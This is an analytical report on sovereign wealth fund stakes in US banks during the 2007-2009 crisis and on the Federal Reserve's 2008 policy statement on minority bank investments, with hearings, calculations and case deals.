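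But bank law does not explain all the caps. Merrill and Morgan Stanley weren't bank holding companies, yet their investors also stayed below 10%. Merrill did own a savings bank, and the law on savings institutions has nearly identical thresholds. Investors also had other reasons to stay below 5% or 10%. An SEC official told the House in March 2008 that anyone with 5% of a listed company's shares must disclose where the money came from and what they intend to do with the stake. A fund that valued its privacy might therefore have chosen 4.9% even without the Bank Holding Company Act. The regulations of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security, used 10% as an indicator that a stake deserved attention.

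### What the firms paid

Abu Dhabi's units paid $825 million a year until they converted. Citigroup was paying common shareholders $2.16 a share annually, a yield of 6.8% at a price of $31.83, so the fund received about $316 million a year more than the same investment in common stock would have paid. In January Citigroup cut its dividend to 32 cents a quarter, as Investment Executive reported, and the difference grew to more than $500 million a year.

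In exchange, the fund bore the full risk of a fall in the shares and gave up part of any rise. The number of shares it would get depended on their price at conversion:

- Below $31.83, it would get 236 million shares, whatever they were worth. At $20, that would be $4.7 billion.
- Between $31.83 and $37.24, it would get shares worth $7.5 billion.
- Above $37.24, it would get 201 million shares. At $50, that would be $10.1 billion.

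The Chinese fund's units had a similar price band, which Xinhua's *CIC gives reference price for MS share purchase* (2007) put at $48.07 to $57.684. GIC and Kuwait accepted a lower payment from Citigroup than Abu Dhabi did, in exchange for a safer security. They could convert at 20% above the market price but did not have to, so if the shares fell they could remain preferred shareholders and collect 7%.

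Temasek took no special dividend but bought its Merrill shares at a discount. The shares had closed at $55.54 before the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill will sell stock worth up to $6.2 billion* (2007), and Temasek paid $48, saving about $690 million on its first $4.4 billion of stock. It had to hold the shares for a year, although it could resell up to half to buyers who accepted the same restriction.

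### Merrill's price protection for Temasek

An investor who buys into a troubled firm risks seeing the firm sell more shares at a much lower price a few months later. Temasek got a promise that covered this risk for a year:

1. Temasek paid $48 a share.
2. If Merrill then sold a large amount of common stock for less, it would owe Temasek the difference on every share Temasek had bought under the agreement.
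3. Merrill could pay in cash or in stock.

In July 2008 Merrill sold new shares at $22.50 each, $25.50 less than Temasek had paid. The difference came to $2.3 billion on the 91.7 million shares Temasek had bought for $4.4 billion, and would have been $2.7 billion if Temasek had also used its whole $600 million option. Merrill announced that it would pay Temasek $2.5 billion. Temasek agreed to spend all of it on the new shares and add $900 million of its own. As a result, only about $6 billion of Merrill's $8.5 billion stock sale was new money.

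The promise to Temasek made raising capital more expensive as Merrill's position got worse. Each further $1 cut in the price of the new shares would have added at least $92 million to what Merrill owed Temasek, at the expense of Merrill's other shareholders. A firm in this position also has a reason to delay selling shares until the protection expires, even though a regulator wants it to raise capital promptly during a crisis.

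After the July sale, Temasek's stake in Merrill rose above 13%, so the 10% limit it had accepted in December was evidently not a fixed policy. A larger stake in Merrill, unlike one in Citigroup, did not risk making Temasek a bank holding company.

### How the investments turned out

By February 2009 GIC's preferred shares in Citigroup had lost 80% of their value and were worth $1.376 billion, according to the Business Times (2009). Citigroup then offered to exchange the January 2008 investors' preferred stock for common stock at $3.25 a share, on the same terms as the US government. Citigroup's share price dropped 37% to $1.55 on the news. GIC's paper loss still shrank from $5.5 billion to $3.6 billion, because its $6.88 billion now bought over 2.1 billion common shares. It would have bought about 230 million at the original conversion price, which was near $30.

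Kuwait had the same offer. Its $3 billion converted into about 920 million shares, worth some $3.7 billion once the price recovered to $4. On the original terms it would have had about 100 million shares, worth $400 million at that price. The fund reportedly sold its stake in December 2009 for $4.1 billion, a profit of $1.1 billion. GIC had sold about half its shares in September 2009 and announced a profit of $1.6 billion on them.

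Abu Dhabi had invested in Citigroup seven weeks earlier and fared much worse. Its units still had to convert at $31.83 or more. At $4 a share, the 236 million shares it was due were worth $940 million. Three years of the 11% payments would have added about $2.5 billion, which would have left the fund with a loss of roughly $4 billion. Citigroup had to offer GIC and Kuwait a good price to get them to give up their preferred stock, but Abu Dhabi's units would become common stock anyway. The fund began arbitration in late 2009, claiming that Citigroup had misled it, and lost in 2011.

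China's fund also lost money on its first purchase. When its units converted, Morgan Stanley's shares traded at about $26, just over half the lowest conversion price. Even counting the 9% payments, the fund was down about a fifth on its investment. Temasek's Merrill shares became Bank of America shares, which Temasek sold in early 2009 at a loss of more than $3 billion, according to press estimates.

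These losses would have made it harder to raise money from the same funds again under any ownership law. By the time the Federal Reserve relaxed its policy in September 2008, the investors best able to provide large sums had already seen the first round of investments lose money.

### The dispute in Congress

Senators were worried about sovereign funds before any of these deals. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs held a hearing on 14 November 2007, twelve days before Citigroup announced the Abu Dhabi deal. Senator Evan Bayh asked why Americans should assume that other countries cared only about financial returns when the United States did not. Senator Jim Webb feared that funds would structure their stakes to escape scrutiny, and wanted CFIUS to consider passive holdings too.

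In February 2008 Karen Shaw Petrou, a financial policy consultant, argued for tighter rules in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. She said a stake could meet every legal test of passivity and still be large enough to influence a firm. She proposed that sovereign funds invest through independent asset managers. If a fund didn't, regulators should presume that a stake above 5% gave it control and require advance approval of the purchase. But she opposed keeping the money out, because several of the investments had reached important firms just in time. She counted $44.3 billion of sovereign investment in American finance, though her total includes all $12.5 billion of Citigroup's January placement, to which a New Jersey state fund and private American investors also contributed.

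Her main example of influence without control was the departure of Citigroup's chief executive in 2007, which Prince Alwaleed, a large Saudi shareholder, had reportedly pressed for. Alwaleed was a private investor, so the case supports her general point about passive stakes better than her specific point about states. There was some evidence for the point about states. In *China's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a report for Congress, Martin (2008) judged that many of the Chinese fund's initial investments appeared political.

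Alvarez spoke for the Federal Reserve before the House in March and the Senate in April. He described the stakes as passive and said the Federal Reserve had welcomed and encouraged efforts to raise capital. A fund that sought control would face the same review as any other investor. The House hearing, *Foreign Government Investment in the U.S. Economy and Financial Sector* (2008), also showed that a foreign government could generally avoid this review by buying the shares directly. Alvarez doubted that the Bank Holding Company Act was the right place to make foreign policy, but Luis Gutierrez, who chaired the hearing, thought the distinction between buying directly and buying through a fund deserved another look.

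Representative Paul Kanjorski raised the most searching objection. He feared that once American banks depended on sovereign money, the funds could demand more control and threaten to let the banks fail. Promises to stay passive don't address this, because the leverage comes from the bank's need for more money. Temasek's second investment in Merrill shows how such leverage might arise, but Temasek got a better price, and there is no sign that it asked for power over the firm. The January investors in Citigroup also got much better terms in 2009, but private shareholders got the same terms.

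Barney Frank, the chairman of the House Committee on Financial Services, took a position between Alvarez's and Kanjorski's. "Given that they need the money, I am glad that it came," he said, but he added that stakes of 9.8% and 9.9% made people suspicious. He wanted regulators to examine purchases of any size by governments more closely. The Republicans Ron Paul and Spencer Bachus warned against driving the money away. Temasek's representative said the company was state-owned but not state-directed, and that its concern was American protectionism.

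The record up to 2010 supports Alvarez on how the funds behaved. Abu Dhabi's fund lost most of its investment and could only go to arbitration, which would be unlikely if it had hidden control over the bank. The record is weaker evidence about Petrou's and Kanjorski's concern, which was what a government might do in a dispute with the United States, because no such dispute involved these stakes.

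### Whether the money depended on avoiding review

Citigroup could raise some money without sovereign funds. In the week of the January placement, it also sold the public $3.17 billion of convertible preferred stock and $3.72 billion of ordinary preferred stock, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Citi in $19 Billion Equity Offerings* (2008). It had planned to sell only about $2 billion of the convertibles, and Emirates 24/7 called the increase a typical sign of strong demand. Public buyers of the convertibles accepted a 6.5% dividend, while GIC got 7%. But the private placement may have reassured these buyers, and it's doubtful that they would have bought another $9.9 billion if GIC and Kuwait had stayed away.

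A one-time review would probably not have deterred most of the funds. China's fund later went through one to keep its Morgan Stanley shares. Petrou noted that several funds had already cleared their investments informally with the relevant agency, so they weren't avoiding regulators. Abu Dhabi's fund is the most doubtful case, because its 4.9% stake also kept it outside the SEC's disclosure rules.

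But a review would have delayed the investment. Abu Dhabi's deal closed on 3 December, a week after the agreement. The Change in Bank Control Act requires 60 days' notice, which would have moved the closing to late January, after Citigroup had reported its $9.83 billion loss. By then the shares had fallen to $24.94, which was 22% below the fund's lowest conversion price. An investor that could still withdraw would have done so or asked for better terms. At the January price, a 4.9% cap would also have limited the fund's investment to about $6.3 billion.

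Most of the $17.4 billion would probably still have been invested if the funds had faced a review of a week or two. A 60-day review would have put Abu Dhabi's $7.5 billion at serious risk. The continuing duties of a bank holding company would have kept out nearly all of the $17.4 billion. No fund with Temasek's portfolio would have become a bank holding company to invest in Citigroup, and none of these funds tried to become one.

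## The Federal Reserve's September 2008 policy statement

On 22 September 2008, the Federal Reserve issued a policy statement that relaxed its view of how much a minority investor could own and do before it counted as controlling a bank. The agency could not change the two fixed tests of control in the Bank Holding Company Act, but it could decide what counted as a "controlling influence", and the statement explained how it would decide. The statement defined a minority investor as a company with 10% to 24.9% of a bank's voting stock.

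The Federal Reserve's short press release, *Board announces the approval of a policy statement on equity investments* (2008), called the statement "additional guidance." Investors' lawyers thought it did more. Simpson Thacher's note to clients the next day, *Federal Reserve Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks* (2008), described the statement as long-awaited and listed three significant changes concerning board seats, total equity and attempts to influence management.

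### The 1982 statement and passivity commitments

The 2008 statement updated one from 1982, when federal law generally stopped a bank holding company from buying more than 5% of the voting shares of a bank outside its home state. Some holding companies expected the law to change, so they bought nonvoting stock in banks they hoped to acquire, along with options or warrants that would give them voting shares once interstate banking became legal. Some also signed merger agreements that would take effect then. Their contracts could require the bank to get the holding company's approval before entering a new business, or make it impractical for anyone else to buy the bank.

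The 1982 text is in the Federal Reserve's *Board Interpretations of Regulation Y*. The agency accepted these investments in principle if the investor left management free to run the bank and could not pass a large block of votes to a buyer of its choice. It suggested giving the bank a right to buy the investor out, so that the bank could escape burdensome contract terms, as a borrower does by repaying a loan early. It also suggested that an agreement cover rights to less than 25% of the voting shares, a figure it took from the Act's definition of control.

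In 1982 the 25% figure applied to rights to voting shares, and the Federal Reserve only expected it to also hold down the investor's share of total equity. By 2008 the Federal Reserve had a guideline that nonvoting investments above 25% of total equity generally raised control issues. The Act sets no explicit limit on nonvoting shares, so the agency largely created the cap on total equity itself.

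Investors also had to deal with passivity commitments. They typically promised three things, as the law firm note WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Issues Guidance on Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* lists:

- not to try to influence the bank's operations, management or strategies;
- not to threaten to sell their shares as a way of influencing management;
- not to solicit proxies, which means asking other shareholders for the right to cast their votes.

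Investors might also promise not to buy more shares, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations*. In return they got some assurance that the Federal Reserve would not treat them as bank holding companies. The firm called these arrangements a patchwork that left some companies unsure when a minority stake would amount to control. In 2019 Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, likened parts of its accumulated practice on control to "gnostic secrets", as Cleary Gottlieb reported. A buyer new to banking would have struggled to learn the rules without a lawyer who had worked on earlier cases. In 2020 the Federal Reserve stopped asking for the standard promises in ordinary cases and said it would be receptive to investors who asked to be released from old ones.

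### The rules before and after

| Subject | Before | From 22 September 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board seats with 10% to 24.9% of the votes | Usually none, except for an investor below 15% where someone else held a larger block | Generally one, or up to two if an approved holding company controls the bank |
| Total equity | Guideline of 25% | Under one-third if the investor has less than 15% of the votes; otherwise still under 25% in most cases |
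| Convertible shares | Voting shares if the holder can convert them or time converts them | Same, but shares that gain votes only after certain transfers can count as nonvoting within the new equity limits |
| Talks with management | Many investors promised not to try to influence it | Investors may argue for any change, without threats |
| Business with the bank | Nothing material, though the Federal Reserve often allowed small dealings | Still limited, case by case |
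| Covenants (contractual restrictions on the bank) | No substantial limits on management's major decisions | Same |

### Board seats

A bank's board typically had nine or ten members, and the Federal Reserve reasoned that an investor with one seat would find it hard to control the bank without other sources of influence. It therefore generally allowed minority investors one seat. Simpson Thacher explained that an investor that wanted a director could now hold up to 24.9% of the votes, compared with 10% before.

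An investor could have two board seats only if another shareholder was a bank holding company that controlled the bank. The Federal Reserve had already approved and supervised that company, which had a duty to support the bank, so the agency expected it to be a strong counterweight to the investor. The investor's seats also had to be proportionate to its stake, rounded to the nearest whole number, and could not exceed a quarter of the board. An investor with 15% of the votes and no larger share of total equity could have two directors on a board of ten (15% of ten is 1.5), but only one on a board of nine (1.35).

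Few banks that needed outside money had a controlling parent of this kind. Willkie's law firm memo *Federal Reserve Issues Policy Statement Liberalizing the Restrictions on Minority Investments* said this condition severely limited the usefulness of the second seat. A bank that did have a healthy parent would already have an obvious place to look for capital.

The Federal Reserve still objected to an investor's director chairing the board or any of its committees. It gave no reason, although a chair presumably has more influence over the agenda than an ordinary member. The director could sit on a committee as long as the investor's representatives held no more than a quarter of its seats and could not make or block its decisions alone. An investor could also send a nonvoting observer to board meetings. The agency said that observers had not given investors a controlling influence in past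 cases.

### Total equity and the size of the cheque

The Federal Reserve counted nonvoting shares for two reasons. An investor with a lot of money in a bank has a strong incentive to influence it. The bank also has reason to listen, because it may need more capital later and because other investors would take the sale of a large block as a bad sign. But nonvoting shareholders cannot help choose the bank's managers. The agency concluded that an investor could own more of the total equity if it held fewer of the votes.

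An investor could now own up to just under one-third of a bank's total equity, provided it held less than 15% of every class of voting stock and would hold less than one-third of each voting class if all its convertible shares were converted. An investor with 15% or more of the votes generally had to stay under 25% of total equity, because the Federal Reserve still thought a larger equity stake usually brought a controlling influence.

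For a bank whose existing shares are worth $6 billion, the formula for the largest cheque under a cap gives

25% cap: 0.25 × $6 billion / 0.75 = $2 billion;

one-third cap: (1/3) × $6 billion / (2/3) = $3 billion.

The investor has to stay under each figure. If all the existing shares carry votes, it can buy almost $1.06 billion of voting stock before it reaches 15% of the votes (0.15 × $6 billion / 0.85). The other $1.94 billion or so has to be nonvoting.

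The bank in the original example needed $3 billion, so one investor could now supply almost all of it, up from two-thirds. If the share price had halved by the time of the deal, the limit would be $1.5 billion, half of what the bank needed. The statement raised the cap by 50% at any given share price, but the cap still tended to shrink when banks were weakest.

The investor also had to give up voting power to put in the extra $1 billion. With just under $2 billion it could buy 24.9% of the votes, but to invest $3 billion it had to accept less than 15%. A pension fund or sovereign wealth fund might not mind. But a buyout firm usually earns its return by changing how a company is run, which is harder with fewer votes.

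### Convertible shares and the four permitted transfers

Investors who bought nonvoting stock often wanted to be able to convert it into voting stock, which is easier to sell. The Federal Reserve kept its existing rule for shares that convert automatically or at the holder's choice, so the policy statement did not loosen the rules for units like those Citigroup sold to Abu Dhabi.

Shares that could not convert while the investor held them carried less influence, in the agency's view, if the investor could transfer them only:

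- to one of its own affiliates or back to the bank;
- in a widespread public distribution;
- in transfers that give no buyer, or group of associated buyers, 2% or more of any class of voting stock;
- to a buyer that would control more than half of the votes without the investor's shares.

The aim was to let an investor leave without handing influence over the bank to someone the Federal Reserve had not approved. The 2% rule prevents one buyer from getting a large block. Under the last option, the buyer gets a large block but has a majority without it, so the transfer does not give the buyer control.

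The $1.94 billion of nonvoting shares in the example would be about 21.6% of the voting stock after conversion. To sell all of them under the 2% rule, the investor would need at least 11 unconnected buyers. It could not charge any of them a premium for a large stake, and if few investors were buying bank shares, it might not find 11. An investor should therefore pay somewhat less for these shares than for ordinary voting stock, which reduces the benefit to the bank.

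### Talks with management

An investor could now argue for changes in any of the bank's policies and operations. It could press the bank to cut its dividend, raise capital, drop a line of business, sell itself to a competitor or replace its managers. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that these were attempts to influence the bank, but held that discussions alone were not the kind of influence the Act was meant to cover.

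The final decision had to stay with the shareholders as a group, the board or the management. An investor could not support its arguments by threatening, openly or implicitly, to sell its shares or start a proxy fight (a campaign to collect other shareholders' votes). It could still vote for a proposal in another shareholder's proxy fight. The Federal Reserve had explained elsewhere in the statement why banks fear the sale of a large block, and its objection to threats follows from the same reasoning. If an investor that owns a third of the equity says it will sell unless the chief executive resigns, the board will find it hard to refuse.

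But the line is hard to draw in practice, because any large shareholder that complains about a bank's strategy could sell if the bank ignores it, and both sides know this. Willkie saw a conflict between the broad permission to argue for changes and a later passage that limited the investor's role in decisions to voting. The firm also saw a problem with the securities disclosures required above 5%, because a fund that honestly disclosed a plan to seek new management might be showing the Federal Reserve that it had exceeded the policy's limits.

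### Business relationships and covenants

The Federal Reserve made much smaller changes to its rules on contracts between investors and banks. A major supplier, customer or lender can pressure a bank by threatening to end the relationship or change its terms, and the Federal Reserve was especially worried about this when the same company also owned a large block of votes. In past cases it had often allowed small dealings, particularly where the investor was closer to 10% of the votes than to 25%. It now said it would consider the size of the business, whether the contract was non-exclusive and at market rates, and whether the bank could end it without penalty. It gave no dollar or percentage limits. A fund that held stakes in a dozen companies would have to check whether any of them did business with the bank, and then guess whether the amount of business was small enough.

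The agency kept its limits on covenants because investors had used them to replace the votes they gave up by buying nonvoting stock. It objected to terms that restricted the bank's decisions about:

- hiring, firing and paying senior executives;
- entering new lines of business or substantially changing operations;
- raising debt or equity;
- merging, selling major assets or making large acquisitions.

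An investor could have narrower protections, such as a right to stop the bank from issuing securities that ranked above the investor's, changing the terms of the investor's shares, or liquidating. The investor could also receive limited financial information and have limited rights to be consulted.

Strict covenants could also prevent an investment from counting towards a bank's regulatory capital. An investment does not count if its terms are inconsistent with safe and sound banking, for example because they unduly restrict management during a crisis. A bank that accepted such terms could receive the money without improving its regulatory ratios. The price protection that Merrill Lynch gave Temasek made later share sales more expensive. The statement does not mention price protection, but the Federal Reserve could reasonably have treated a similar promise by a bank as a term that inhibits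 raising capital.

### Three invented deals

The following deals all involve a bank with $6 billion of existing voting shares and ten directors, none of whom represents a controlling shareholder.

| Deal | Votes | Share of total equity | Cheque | Other terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14.9% | 33% | $2.96 billion | One director; nonvoting shares convert only after a permitted transfer |
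| B | 20% | 28% | $2.33 billion | Two directors |
| C | 9.9% at first | 30% | $2.57 billion | Nonvoting shares convert automatically after three years; veto over the choice of chief executive; exclusive software contract with the bank |

Deal A is within the statement's limits. The fund holds less than 15% of the votes and less than one-third of total equity, so the Federal Reserve would not expect it to have a controlling influence. The fund would probably still have to give 60 days' notice under the Change in Bank Control Act, because it has more than 10% of the votes. If the bank could not wait, the fund could cut its votes to 9.9% and buy more nonvoting shares instead.

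Deal B gives the fund one director too many, because no holding company controls the bank. It also exceeds the 25% equity guideline for an investor with 15% or more of the votes. The fund could keep its 20% of the votes and invest just under $2 billion, so the bank would raise at least $333 million less. Or it could cut its votes below 15% and still invest the full $2.33 billion by taking more nonvoting stock. The bank would prefer the second option, but a fund that had asked for two directors might well choose the first.

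Deal C gives the fund control under the statute itself. Shares that convert automatically count as voting shares immediately, which puts the fund at 30%, and no policy statement can exempt an investor above 25%. Replacing automatic conversion with the four permitted transfers would bring the fund back to 9.9% of the votes and 30% of total equity, which is within the limits. The fund would also have to give up its veto over the chief executive. The Federal Reserve would still have to judge the software contract. Its exclusivity counts against it, but the Federal Reserve might accept it if the amounts were small.

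### Investor groups and case-by-case judgment

None of the three deals involves several funds investing together. Suppose three funds inspect a bank together, agree on a price, and each buy 14.9% of the votes. Each might satisfy the statement alone, but regulators could decide that the funds formed a single association with 44.7% of the votes. The Federal Reserve said in a footnote that simultaneous investments often raise this question, but that it was beyond the statement's scope. It did not address silo funds either.

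Willkie pointed out another gap. The statement technically did not apply to savings institutions, including Washington Mutual, because a different agency regulated them. Yet they needed capital as badly as many banks did.

Even a single investor in an ordinary bank could stay within the numerical limits and still be found to control the bank. The Federal Reserve said that control would depend on all the facts and circumstances, including how much influence the investor exercised after the deal. It had defended this approach in 1982, arguing that legitimate business arrangements were too complex for rigid rules. That is a fair point, since an investor given a fixed list of forbidden terms would look for terms that were not on it.

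Uncertainty about control still costs investors money. The $5 billion fund described earlier, with $500 million in a bank and $4.5 billion in industrial companies, might estimate a 5% chance that the Federal Reserve later finds it controls the bank. If it then had to sell the companies at a 10% discount, it would lose $450 million, so the expected cost is $22.5 million, or 4.5% of its investment in the bank. In most cases it could probably sell bank shares or give up its board seat instead, which would be cheaper. But it might have to sell the shares during a crisis, when they would fetch very little.

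### Whether the Federal Reserve loosened too little

The law firm Davis Polk argued in its *Comment Letter on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019) that the limits were still too tight. It said that when Congress added the controlling-influence test in 1970, it meant to catch only "actual control". James Robertson, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, used that phrase when he explained the test to the House, as did Thomas Ashley, the representative who introduced it. On this reading, the test covered investors who actually ran a bank with less than 25% of the votes, and the Federal Reserve went beyond it in 1984 when it began to treat lesser influence as control.

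The Federal Reserve's main argument in 2008 was that Congress cannot have reserved the word "control" for investors who always get their way. A shareholder with 25% of the votes has control under the Act, yet usually cannot decide matters alone. Davis Polk replied that the test based on electing a majority of directors does describe actual control, and that Congress had that higher standard in mind. Both sides cite the same 1977 decision, about a company called Patagonia. Davis Polk reads it as requiring actual control, while the Federal Reserve reads it as showing that an investor can have a controlling influence without being able to "carry their point".

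The 1969 speeches support Davis Polk's historical argument more than the Federal Reserve's, but the wording of the Act permits the Federal Reserve's reading, which the 1997 appeals court decision supports. The Federal Reserve rejected the firm's position in 2020. Davis Polk's legal argument does not settle whether a looser test would be good policy, and the firm has an interest in the answer because it advises on such investments.

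The Federal Reserve's 2020 changes are better evidence that some of the 2008 limits were unnecessary. That year it declined to presume control when an investor threatens to sell its shares or solicits proxies on an issue, and it recognized that the possibility of investors leaving imposes useful discipline on managers. It also extended the one-third limit on total equity to investors with 15% or more of the votes. In the example, the holder of 24.9% of the votes could then have invested almost $3 billion instead of $2 billion, though the extra money would have helped banks most in 2008. The change does not prove that the agency was wrong to be careful in 2008, because by 2020 it had 12 more years of experience and was not in the middle of a banking crisis.

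### Whether investors got influence without responsibility

The opposite complaint is that the statement weakened the link between power over a bank and the duty to support it, which the Federal Reserve described as a basic principle of the Act. An investor with a third of the equity, a director and permission to lobby for a merger has a good deal of power and no such duty. *Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* warned in 2008 that the change might encourage shareholder activism. When the Federal Reserve proposed its newer rule in 2019, it reported that at least one commenter had objected that companies might gain greater influence over banks without coming under bank regulation. Federal Financial Analytics' *BHC/Bank Control Criteria* (2020) expected the final rule to make alliances between banks and technology firms easier as long as the stakes were not large, which would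 trouble anyone who wants to keep banking separate from commerce.

The concern about gambling is weaker than it looks because the investor's money gives shareholders more to lose. In the earlier example of an even bet to gain $600 million or lose $1.1 billion, shareholders with $500 million at stake expected to gain $50 million. If an investor buys one-third of the bank with $250 million of new money, shareholders have $750 million at stake and expect to lose $75 million on the same bet (half of $600 million, minus half of $750 million). The new investor's share of that loss is $25 million, so it has a reason to oppose the bet.

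A larger bet could still tempt them, and a controlling owner with a duty to add funds would be even safer. But a bank short of capital in September 2008 usually could not choose between such an owner and a minority investor. If no investor came forward, the bank was left with its existing shareholders, who also had no duty to support it and had less money at risk.

The concern about commerce is harder to dismiss, because new capital does not stop an investor from seeking favours for its other companies. The limits on business relationships, covenants and board seats address that risk, so the case for keeping them is stronger than the case for the cap on nonvoting investment. The Federal Reserve probably could have allowed larger nonvoting stakes in 2008 at little risk, but it would have been harder to offer buyout funds the influence they wanted without giving up the purpose of the Act.

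### The statement's legal status

The Federal Reserve's rulebook still included the statement as Section 225.144 in May 2026. But the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, has no section with that number. eCFR's *Bank Holding Companies and Change in Bank Control (Regulation Y)*, current to 15 July 2026, skips from 225.143, the 1982 statement, to 225.145.

The same gap appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011, 2020), so it does not reflect a recent repeal. The Federal Reserve most likely gave the statement a section number in 2008 but never had it added to the code. When the agency listed its earlier guidance in 2020, it gave a code section for the 1982 statement but only a date for the 2008 one. The 2020 control rule overrides the 2008 statement where the two conflict and leaves the rest in effect, as Goodwin (2020) confirmed.

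## Whether the 2008 statement brought in private capital

The Federal Reserve wanted its 2008 statement to bring private equity money into banks, according to Comizio, Douglas and Kaplan's *Federal Reserve Board Modifies Long-Standing Minority Investment Guidance* (2008), a law firm's note to clients. Another client note, Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve Board Policy Statement On Equity Investments In Banks* (2008), predicted only "incremental relief".

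Four prominent minority investments from 2008 and 2009 support the more cautious forecast. Only one clearly used the new limits, and it was by far the smallest. But these four deals are not a full count, and the statement may have helped smaller banks more.

| Investor and firm | Agreed | Investor's money | Votes | Share of total equity | Board | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
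| TPG in Washington Mutual | April 2008 | $2.0 billion of $7.2 billion raised | About 13.5% (estimate) | Same | One director, one observer | Regulators seized the savings bank in September 2008 |
| Corsair in National City | April 2008 | $985 million of $7 billion raised | Under 14% (estimate) | Same | One director | PNC agreed to buy the company in October 2008 |
| Mitsubishi UFJ in Morgan Stanley | September 2008 | $9 billion | 22% after conversion in 2011 | 21%, counting convertible shares as converted | One director, two from 2011 | Kept and enlarged its stake |
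| Warburg Pincus in Webster Financial | July 2009 | $115 million | 9.9%, then 15.2% | 15.2%, or 23.9% with warrants | One director | More than doubled its money |

### Two deals under the old policy

TPG, a private equity firm, led the investment in Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings and loan company. Washington Mutual's *Form 8-K* (2008) gives the amounts but not TPG's percentage. CFO, a business magazine, reported that cutting the quarterly dividend from 15 cents to 1 cent a share would save about $490 million a year, which implies about 875 million existing shares. The investors' securities became another 823 million shares once the preferred stock converted. TPG's founding partner Bonderman (2008) reported that the firm held 229 million of these, or about 13.5% of the existing and new shares combined.

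The Federal Reserve's policy on minority investors did not cover savings institutions, so neither the old limits nor the new ones applied to this deal. The policy did cover National City, a bank holding company in Cleveland. Corsair Capital, an investment firm that specializes in financial companies, supplied $985 million of the $7 billion that National City raised from investors, according to Willkie (2008). Corsair's vice chairman joined National City's board. If all the investors paid the same price, Corsair held 14% of the new shares and therefore less than 14% of the company. The old policy could allow an investor with a stake of that size to have a director on the board, so Corsair's investment probably complied with it.

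The two companies thus raised over $14 billion in one month without the statement's help, but they had to sell shares below the market price. Washington Mutual's investors paid $8.75 a share, a 33% discount. National City's investors were to pay about $5 a share when the stock traded at $8.33, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Calculated Risk's *National City Close to $6 Billion Cash Infusion* (2008).

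TPG also received warrants to buy another 57 million shares. If Washington Mutual sold more than $500 million of stock below $8.75 a share within 18 months, or sold itself for less than that price, it had to compensate TPG and other investors who had agreed not to resell their shares. Temasek got similar protection from Merrill Lynch.

Neither bank survived the year as an independent company. Regulators seized Washington Mutual's savings bank in late September and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. The parent company then filed for bankruptcy, as American Banker's *Washington Mutual Director Bonderman Resigns* recounts. TPG had invested in the company less than six months earlier and still held shares in it.

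National City agreed in October to merge into PNC, a larger bank, for 0.0392 of a PNC share per National City share, as PNC disclosed. An investor who had paid $5 a share for National City would have broken even only if PNC's shares were worth about $128, but they were trading at less than half that.

### Two deals after the statement

Mitsubishi UFJ, Japan's largest financial group, announced its investment in Morgan Stanley on the day the Federal Reserve issued the statement (ThinkAdvisor, *MORGAN STANLEY TO SELL STAKE TO MITSUBISHI UFJ FINANCIAL, BECOMES BANK-HOLDING COMPANY*, 2008), so the two companies must have started negotiating earlier.

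Mitsubishi already controlled a US bank, so it needed approval to buy more than 5% of Morgan Stanley regardless of the policy on minority investors. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Acquisition of Interests in a Bank Holding Company* (2009) shows that the agency approved a stake of up to 24.9% on 6 October 2008, two weeks after the announcement. The agency gave the other regulators 10 days to comment instead of the usual 30 and waived public notice. Mitsubishi had to promise not to exercise a controlling influence over Morgan Stanley.

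On 13 October 2008, Morgan Stanley sold Mitsubishi $7.8 billion of convertible preferred stock and $1.2 billion of non-convertible preferred stock, both paying 10% a year (Morgan Stanley 2008). At the original price of $25.25, the convertible shares would have become 309 million common shares. In 2011 Mitsubishi exchanged them for 385 million, a quarter more, in a deal that ended their 10% dividend. The Japan Times (2011) reported that the Federal Reserve also allowed Mitsubishi a second director. The 2008 statement would not have allowed this, because no other company controlled Morgan Stanley. The Federal Reserve may have been more generous to Mitsubishi because it already supervised the company.

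The clearest use of the 2008 statement was at Webster Financial, a Connecticut bank holding company. In July 2009, the private equity firm Warburg Pincus agreed to buy shares at $10 each, slightly above the last closing price of $9.63. The agreement allowed Warburg Pincus one director and capped its stake at 24.9% of the votes and of total equity. It also provided for nonvoting shares that would convert into voting shares only in transfers the 2008 statement permitted, according to Webster Financial's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2009).

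Warburg benefited from the change on board seats, though it did not need the new one-third limit on total equity. Its stake would rise to 15.2% of the votes, a level at which the old policy generally allowed no director. Under that policy, it could have kept its director by holding 9.9% of the votes, which cost $70 million, and taking the other $45 million of its investment in nonvoting shares.

Webster wanted to sell common stock because investors and regulators were judging banks by their Tier 1 common equity, the shareholders' funds that absorb losses first. The statement therefore improved a $115 million deal and may have been necessary for it. In late 2008, shortly after the Federal Reserve relaxed its control rules, the two sides first discussed how to fit a minority stake within them. But by the time they signed, Webster had already received $400 million from the Treasury.

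Warburg still had to go through a review under the Change in Bank Control Act. It paid $40 million at signing and the other $75 million 80 days later, after the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston cleared the larger stake. It also gave passivity commitments, including a promise that it and its affiliates would do no business with Webster beyond keeping up to $500,000 on deposit there. The Federal Reserve (2012) later let them do up to $1 million of business a year. Warburg evidently thought the investment was worth these restrictions. American Banker reported that it put in another $37 million in 2010 and eventually received nearly $400 million.

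Some of the obstacles came from outside banking law. Webster's own charter barred anyone from buying 10% of its stock without the consent of holders of two-thirds of the shares, and the New York Stock Exchange required a shareholder vote on large share issues. Warburg protected itself against a refusal by obtaining warrants to buy 5.5 million shares at $2.50 each if shareholders had not approved the deal by the end of February 2010. At Webster's October share price of $12.91, those warrants would have been worth about $57 million, half of what Warburg had invested. The shareholders approved the deal, so the warrants expired.

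### Why the statement's effect is hard to isolate

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, went bankrupt one week before the Federal Reserve issued the statement. Washington Mutual failed a few days after it, and within a month the Treasury was planning to buy shares in banks. Mondaq's *The Fed Eases Restrictions On Private Equity Investments In Banks* (2008) mentions that the Treasury announced its plan while the article was being written.

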